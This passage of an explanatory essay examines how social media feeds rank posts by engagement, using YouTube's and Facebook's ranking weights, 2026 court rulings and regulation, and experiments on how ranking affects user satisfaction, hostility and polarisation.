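Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the number of points that action is worth. The models learn the probabilities from data, but the company's staff choose the weights. Even a perfect prediction of who will comment wouldn't determine how much a comment should count.

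A feed might have two posts to show a user, a friend's holiday photos and a neighbour's call to ban dogs from the local park. A like is worth 1 point, and the company is deciding whether a comment should be worth 5 or 30.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Dog ban | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

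The photos rank first when a comment is worth 5 points, and the dog ban post ranks first when it is worth 30. The two posts tie at 12.5 points, with a score of 0.425 each. The predictions are the same at every weight and may be entirely accurate, but they don't cover whether the comments are friendly or whether the user is glad to have seen the post.

Raising the weight also affects what people write. Anyone who wants an audience will notice that arguments now reach more people than photos do, and may start more of them, so the posts available to rank change as well as their order.

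### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

Cristos Goodrow, then a YouTube vice-president of engineering, gave the company's account of two changes to its main target in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The early system relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time, and it later added surveys that ask viewers whether a video was worth watching.

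Three invented videos show what each change was meant to repair. Suppose YouTube shows each of them 100 times:

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes | Viewers who rate it 4 or 5 stars | Minutes that count as valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with a misleading title | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 8 | 5 | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Long political rant | 3 | 25 | 75 | 30% | 22.5 |

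Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, although most people leave it within seconds. Ranking by watch time moves that video to the bottom but puts the rant first, because a few people watch the rant for a long time. The repair lesson comes first only when the ranking includes what viewers thought of the videos.

According to Goodrow, views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube introduced watch time, but the company kept the change. Some of those lost views were probably clicks that viewers regretted. But views would also fall if people watched longer videos, so the drop alone doesn't show that viewers were better off.

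In *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book on corporate goals by the investor John Doerr, Goodrow recalls that YouTube set a target in 2012 of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. YouTube reached it in October 2016. The target suited the company because longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements, and it gave video makers a reason to stretch their videos.

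YouTube meant the surveys to separate time that viewers value from time they regret. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the rating they would have given.

A satisfaction survey measures time well spent better than clicks do, but the people who answer it may differ from those who don't. A viewer may also give five stars to a video full of false medical advice, because the rating records only what the viewer thought of the video, not what happened afterwards.

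YouTube therefore also uses rules that don't depend on what viewers like. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its content policies or that misinform people in harmful ways. That December it reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos when it had recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

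### Do the recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

Critics of the watch-time target have argued that YouTube keeps people watching by recommending steadily more extreme videos. Research on this claim is mixed, partly because the studies measured different things and YouTube changed its system while researchers were studying it.

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and tracked the people who commented on them. Many who commented on white nationalist videos had earlier commented on milder channels that criticised political correctness. This shows that people moved towards more extreme channels, but recommendations may not have caused the move, because people whose views are hardening will look for different videos under any ranking system.

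*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested the recommendations with about 100,000 automated accounts, each trained to watch videos with a particular political slant. YouTube recommended more videos with the same slant, especially to accounts on the far right. The share of recommended videos from extremist or conspiracy channels grew as the accounts followed more recommendations, but remained small.

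Automated accounts click on whatever their programmers choose, so their viewing may differ from that of real people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020 (*Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, 2023). Most of the viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They usually subscribed to these channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos.

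Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept copying the person's viewing, while others only followed recommendations. On average, the videos watched by the accounts that followed recommendations were less partisan than those the real people chose. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos.

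The evidence since 2019 suggests that YouTube's recommendations rarely draw in people who weren't already interested in extreme videos, though they do recommend such videos to people who were. This evidence can't show what happened between 2012 and 2018, when watch time was the main target and YouTube had not yet restricted borderline videos. Outside researchers can no longer run experiments on that system.

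### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would change the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions", mostly with friends and family. He warned that people would spend less time on Facebook but said that the time would be more valuable. He also admitted that the old kind of engagement, such as passively watching viral videos, was a poor guide to what was good for users.

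Facebook also had a business reason for the change. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, an essay on documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, notes that user engagement was declining at the time. It repeats the points that Facebook gave to each action, as The Wall Street Journal had published them:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
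| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on how the people involved knew each other, for example as friends or as members of the same group.

According to an internal note that CNN Business obtained, staff had little more than a month to choose the first version's weights using "rigorous research and science", so they surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's own data. Facebook turned users' answers about what they found meaningful into fixed points for each type of action, so a comment earned its points whether it congratulated somebody or insulted them.

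Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the results. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that he pointed to a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed or argued with one another about race. At 30 points each, 16,000 comments would be worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people.

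BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so Peretti was not a neutral source. But the Journal also reported that European political parties had described the same incentive, telling Facebook's researchers that they were posting more attacks because of the new formula. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is adversarial failure, because the parties knew roughly what Facebook was counting and supplied more of it.

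A 2019 report, described in Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Some of this may reflect angrier politics in those years, since the report had no way to compare Facebook with and without the change.

### The weight on anger

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 each counted five times as much as a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation based on the leaked documents. The company theorised that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged.

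One Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

Facebook reduced the weight of emoji reactions in steps, eventually setting angry reactions to zero and love and sad reactions to two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* stresses that the company made the final cut because users disliked seeing angry reactions, not because of any effect on society. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, says that reducing the weight limited the spread of the harmful posts.

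Another weakness in the formula, according to the same summary, was that it set no limit on a post's score. Facebook lowered the scores of some problematic posts, but this made little difference to the most popular ones. For example, a post with 10,000 points would still be far ahead of an ordinary post with 300 after its score was halved. Facebook also gave posts with live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and lowered the maximum to 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

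Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that the 2018 formula was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. She said that significant internal and external research had led to the change, and that the company tested several versions before launching one.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* also objects to how the Post told the story. It argues that engineers had to give the new signal some weight, and that it was reasonable to assume an emoji expressed a stronger feeling than a like. This is a fair defence of the first choice, since all five emojis got the same weight and nobody had singled out anger, but a weaker one of how long the weight stayed above zero after an employee had predicted the problem and the company's data had confirmed it.

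### Did the proxy fail, or did it serve the company?

Facebook's counts of comments and reactions were broadly accurate, unlike the false Soviet and Chinese grain reports, but its formula did not account for whether an interaction did anyone any good. It was a poor proxy for the aim Zuckerberg announced, because thousands of strangers insulting one another could score higher than a conversation between two old friends.

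The new formula plainly didn't ruin Facebook's business. Revenue rose from about $41 billion in 2017 to $118 billion in 2021, though most of that growth had other causes, such as Instagram and better-targeted advertising. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026) say social media companies measure success by time spent, which brings in advertising money. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll says the companies would deny any intention to addict people and would say they optimise engagement.

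Some decisions suggest that Facebook valued the score for its own sake. The Wall Street Journal reported that in April 2020 staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare, because such posts often contained misinformation. Facebook had already done this for political and health posts. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change, but according to an internal message the company would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the phrase referred to the score, which was originally meant to protect users.

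However, the company didn't always choose more engagement. Soon after the 2018 announcement, it said that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. It lost some advertising in the short run as a result. Zuckerberg may have expected that users who talked to their friends would keep using Facebook, and that the company would gain from this in the long run. If so, the change was an attempt to find a better proxy for revenue as well as for users' wellbeing.

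Merrill and Oremus report that when Facebook set the angry reaction's weight in its feed ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their level of activity didn't change. So for at least part of the time, the company had been spreading harmful posts without gaining anything from it.

Facebook's 2018 formula is best described as a failure for users and a partial success for the company. It is closer to the case of the commercial hens, whose breeders also got more of what they counted, than to Goodhart's money equation, which stopped working for the Bank of England itself. A company that benefits from a flawed proxy has less reason to correct it than one misled by it, and most of the recent pressure for change has come from courts and governments.

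### American courts

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features (Verfassungsblog, *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being*, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

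In March a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safeguards for children. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution. As with Iowa's nitrate, the producer's own figures leave out the harm to other people.

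The judge ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day, and to hide like counts on their accounts by default. Meta must also display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots. The changes are to last five years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (2026). They apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to start them. Meta said it would appeal.

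Biedscheid left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations unrestricted because Meta's competitors use them too, and he reasoned that a ban on Meta alone would harm the company. The order therefore caps how much engagement Meta can get from a child in New Mexico but doesn't change what the feed maximises. A rule for every platform would meet the judge's concern, which is one argument for legislation instead of separate lawsuits.

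In a larger case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying to prove in an Oakland court that Meta had designed its apps to keep young people hooked. The case ended without a ruling when Meta settled with the states on 26 August (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A separate agreement for Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

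The sum is roughly Meta's revenue for one month of 2025, so the promised changes to its apps may matter more than the money. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. This is stricter than the New Mexico order, but its effect depends on how many families leave the default in place.

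### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The act doesn't use the term "addictive design" (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026), so the European Commission, which enforces the act, has to rely on these general duties to address it.

In February 2026 the Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. When the target is engagement, the same behaviour counts as success. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

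The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and that Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion. Meta has the right to reply, and the Commission can impose a fine only after a final decision.

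In November the Commission told TikTok to change the ranking in its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission has also proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which have not yet been adopted. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

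### What researchers know about addictive design

Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed the evidence in *Addictive online design*, published on 11 November 2026. They describe addictive design as an attempt to capture attention and maximise engagement, and discuss the business model that rewards it and the psychological mechanisms that make it work. They are more cautious about its effects, writing that problematic use "might result" and that there are "potential risks" to wellbeing. The review also covers how well different policies work, where evidence is missing and what researchers still dispute.

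One gap is the meaning of "addictive". Gad el Rab (2026), in a review for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, found no agreed definition of digital addiction or agreed criteria for diagnosing it. The day after the Commission's review appeared, the American technology think tank ITIF (2026) cited the EU's own research to argue that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It said the Commission had confused addiction with attention, and that a ban on features that lead to "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television.

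ITIF is right that a long session doesn't prove addiction, just as high watch time doesn't prove satisfaction. Regulators who judged an app only by hours of use would be relying on the same flawed proxy as the companies, but treating more hours as bad instead of good. Still, a feature can harm people without causing a diagnosable disorder. Someone who regularly stays up later than they meant to has lost something they wanted, even if they aren't addicted.

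It is also hard to tell which features cause harm. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence will be weaker for each feature "tested one by one", because the combination is what matters. If so, banning autoplay alone might achieve little, and a study that found no effect from autoplay alone would not show that the whole app is harmless. Livingstone also said there is ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to these designs.

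### Australia's opt-out

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government released draft legislation for consultation that would require platforms to let users choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. Under the scheme, called "My Feed, My Way", platforms would have to notify both new and existing users of the choice (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Platforms that don't comply would face fines of up to A$109 million (Pearlman, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, 2026).

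Most of the experts Pearlman cites would have preferred an opt-in system, with the algorithm switched off unless a user asks for it. Many people dismiss a pop-up without reading it, so under an opt-out system they would keep the engagement-ranked feed, and the company could present their inaction as a preference.

An opt-out also helps only if the alternative is worth using. Larry Magid, an online-safety campaigner who sits on Meta's safety advisory council, switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and went back. He said the algorithm was benefiting him in some ways (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*). Magid would rather make recommendations less aggressive and give more weight to the friends, communities and interests people have actively chosen. Facebook said in 2018 that it wanted something similar, so the result of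 Magid's change would depend on how the company measured it.

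## Experiments on whether engagement ranking gives users what they want

Larry Magid's return to Facebook's ranked feed looks like evidence that the ranking was giving him what he wanted. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour in this way a revealed preference, as distinct from a stated preference, which is what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, so it serves users well only if they rarely click, watch or scroll against their better judgement. Researchers have tested this by asking people about the posts in their feeds, and by changing the feeds to see what happens.

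### How more use can mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media company to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it. The host means well, but the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post, and if the post is tempting enough, the user scrolls on without thinking. The considered self weighs the whole visit, and the researchers treat its wishes as what the user really wants. The considered self decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only after a post that doesn't tempt the impulsive self.

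The model has four quantities. The average value of a post to the considered self is v, and the value of whatever else the user could be doing is W. The chance that the considered self still wants more after each post is q. The chance that a post tempts the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

At first the considered self is happy to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 – q) posts on average, and each post brings a net benefit of v – W. Then it has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as the posts are tempting, which takes another p/(1 – p) posts on average. These posts bring no benefit and use up time worth W each. In total,

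posts seen = 1/(1 – q) + p/(1 – p)

net benefit = (v – W)/(1 – q) – pW/(1 – p).

If the expected net benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the considered self wants to see 10 posts on average. The third column of the table shows what happens if the company makes its posts more tempting but no better. In the last column, more tempting posts are also somewhat better, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p.

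| Chance that a post tempts the user (p) | Posts seen | Net benefit, posts no better | Net benefit, posts also better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, use rises steadily while the benefit to the user falls, until the user abruptly gives up the app. Use would also rise to 13 posts if the company held the considered self's interest for longer, with q at about 0.92 and p at 0. The net benefit would then be 6.5 instead of 2, but a company that records only the length of visits couldn't distinguish the two cases.

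In the last column, engagement is a good guide until p reaches 0.5 and a bad one after that, an example of extremal failure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases, the company that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit and on the verge of quitting.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so giving up advertising would not solve the problem if the company still judged happiness by how long users stayed. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that people can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, and that their considered preferences are always right. But someone who plans to read about tax reform and watches comedy instead may not have made a mistake.

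### What Twitter users thought of their ranked tweets

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users directly, in February 2023, whether they wanted the posts in their feeds. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

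The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opposing party | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
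| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | –0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. People also liked its tweets better overall than those in a list sorted by time, but only very slightly, and they liked the political tweets in the time-sorted list better. The ranked political tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other party.

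Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same roughly twenty tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and –1 if the person didn't want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and its tweets made people happier.

However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore become an echo chamber.

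This result may come partly from the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards the other party, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more tweets from their own side. They built these feeds from survey answers and did not test them in everyday use.

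The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the survey covered only one point in time. It may also understate the ranking's influence, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the ranking has shown them, and writers may have learned to post what ranks highly. Both effects would make the newest tweets more like the ranked ones.

### Replying to posts people object to

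People also engage with posts because they disagree with them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied whether this affects what X (formerly Twitter) shows its users. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 Americans and surveyed their basic values using a standard psychological scale of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. They then scored the posts on the same scale.

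People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team explain that people mostly respond to posts by liking them, and engage with plenty of posts that reflect their own values. People reply less often, and when they do, it is often to posts that clash with their values. X's ranking appeared to learn more from replies than from likes.

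Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they could still dominate a ranking formula. If someone likes 93 posts and replies to 7, and a like is worth 1 point and a reply 15, the likes add up to 93 points and the replies to 105. The person then sees more of the posts they were arguing with, and replies to some of those too.

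In their own article, the researchers report that users are more likely to reply to posts they disagree with than to posts they find more palatable. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* extends this pattern from replies to engagement in general. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a company could give less weight to replies from angry strangers and still rank by engagement.

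Epstein and colleagues observed X's ranking but didn't change it, so they could not prove that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave their explanation some support by saying that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of posts meant to provoke anger. The company had recently given that prediction 15 times as much weight for friends' posts, and Bier said this had reduced these provocative posts by an order of magnitude. Outsiders could check this if X published its data.

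The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers found evidence that Democrats object more to the posts they reply to, but Epstein told 404 Media that there may also be more right-wing content on X. Replies may therefore not explain all of the mismatch.

People may also want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to know that a politician plans to sell off a forest. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see each tweet, which measures what users want more directly than comparing values does. Both studies, though, suggest that engagement ranking does worst where people disagree.

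### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how hiding some unpleasant posts affects social media use. According to a co-author's account in ProMarket, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For a randomly chosen group of these users, the extension spent six weeks hiding posts and comments that software predicted at least two in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

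People in that group spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, a combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent some of the lost time on other social media, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

Toxic posts bring in some engagement, which gives companies a reason to keep them. This doesn't show whether users who spent less time on Facebook were better or worse off. The extension's strict rule may have hidden some posts that most readers would have been happy to see.

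The researchers also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who dislikes the posts should ask for more, even if they couldn't resist clicking. By this measure, some toxic posts made people worse off and others did not, so clicks were an unreliable guide to welfare.

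Removing the ranking altogether can hurt a company much more. Kalra (2024) ran an experiment with 5 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, in which some saw random posts instead of ranked ones. Those users saw 27% less content hostile to minorities, but they also used the app 35% less. Random posts may have bored them or made it easier to stop scrolling. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users would be worse off in the first case and better off in the second, and the fall in use is consistent with either.

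### Political effects of switching the ranking on and off

Users may not notice every effect of a feed, particularly if it gradually changes their political views. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to test whether Facebook and Instagram feeds affected users' politics. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

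In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Again, attitudes did not change. A third experiment removed reshared posts, with the same result.

One objection to the chronological experiment is that Facebook's ranking wasn't in its usual state. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes after the election to limit false claims about voter fraud, which reduced misinformation in the feed. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual. This matters most for their findings on misinformation, and doesn't show that they missed an effect on attitudes.

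Later experiments on X did find political effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but moved political posts up or down if they expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. They used a language model to find these posts. The 1,256 participants used their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, some saw far fewer of these posts, some saw more, and the rest saw an unchanged feed.

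The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the end of the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts.

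The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people see their opponents, but it does not show that engagement ranking favours such posts. The researchers found that political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. They measured attitudes only one day after the experiment, and studied people who used X on a computer and whose feeds already contained political content.

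*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

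| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X, standard deviations | +0.14 | –0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events, standard deviations | +0.12 | no significant change |
| Think the criminal investigations into Trump are unacceptable, percentage points | +5.5 | –1.0 (not significant) |
| Hostility between parties and party loyalty | no significant change | no significant change |
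| Wellbeing | no significant change | no significant change |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. The ranking showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some people started following those accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so the effect lasts. People who had switched the ranking on would have seen 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had left it off.

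This could explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. Most users had probably spent years with a ranked feed, and turning it off for a few months didn't undo their choices about whom to follow. The half of the experiment that switched ranking off had about 3,800 people, compared with 1,200 in the other half, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

But people who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated than those who kept the default, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees. The results also depend on X's ranking in 2023, which favoured conservative posts. A ranking that promoted both sides equally might not have moved opinion in one direction.

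Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties, while Piccardi and colleagues found one. These results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine in ten of the most hostile posts, while the switch to a chronological feed that Gauthier and colleagues studied changes many things at once and leaves many hostile posts in place.

The change in whom people follow makes it harder to measure what they want, because their choices partly reflect the earlier ranking. The shift towards conservative views is a smaller problem for measurement, and it doesn't in itself show that the feed served people badly.

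### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Researchers usually have to alter feeds from outside, without knowing exactly how the company ranks posts. But Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University used this to compare three feeds among 2,000 participants over eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest posts first. The third moved constructive posts up and moved toxic posts and those by very frequent posters down.

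Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and almost 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to overestimate other users' tolerance of toxic posts. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

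This suggests that a less hostile feed can be at least as enjoyable, but not that people would use it as much. The study's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, shows that participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Participants who found their feed dull couldn't stop using it without leaving the study. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

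The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for researchers to design better feeds, led to a longer test on larger platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either left their feeds alone or applied one of five changes:

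- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same, and also moving down insults, outrage and other hostile posts;
- showing posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable;
- adding news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

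Averaged over the five changes, a combined measure of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. The estimated effects of all five changes were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant alone: the one that also moved hostile posts down, and the one that added news.

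Time spent on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by about 12 seconds, while time on X rose by about 19 seconds. The rise is surprising if X was already showing people whatever would keep them there longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes reduce polarisation without losing any use, although Facebook use did fall slightly.

The changes had no significant effect on users' wellbeing, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other party, although their trust in other people rose slightly. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the feeds with added news or added posts that contradicted stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read and that the new posts may have replaced ones people valued.

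The added news therefore reduced polarisation the most but also worsened people's experiences. A more peaceful society and an enjoyable feed are both reasonable goals, but different people hold them. A company that ranked posts to reduce polarisation would be choosing for its users, much as it does when it ranks by engagement. The feed that moved hostile posts down was a better compromise because it reduced polarisation almost as much without significantly worsening people's experiences.

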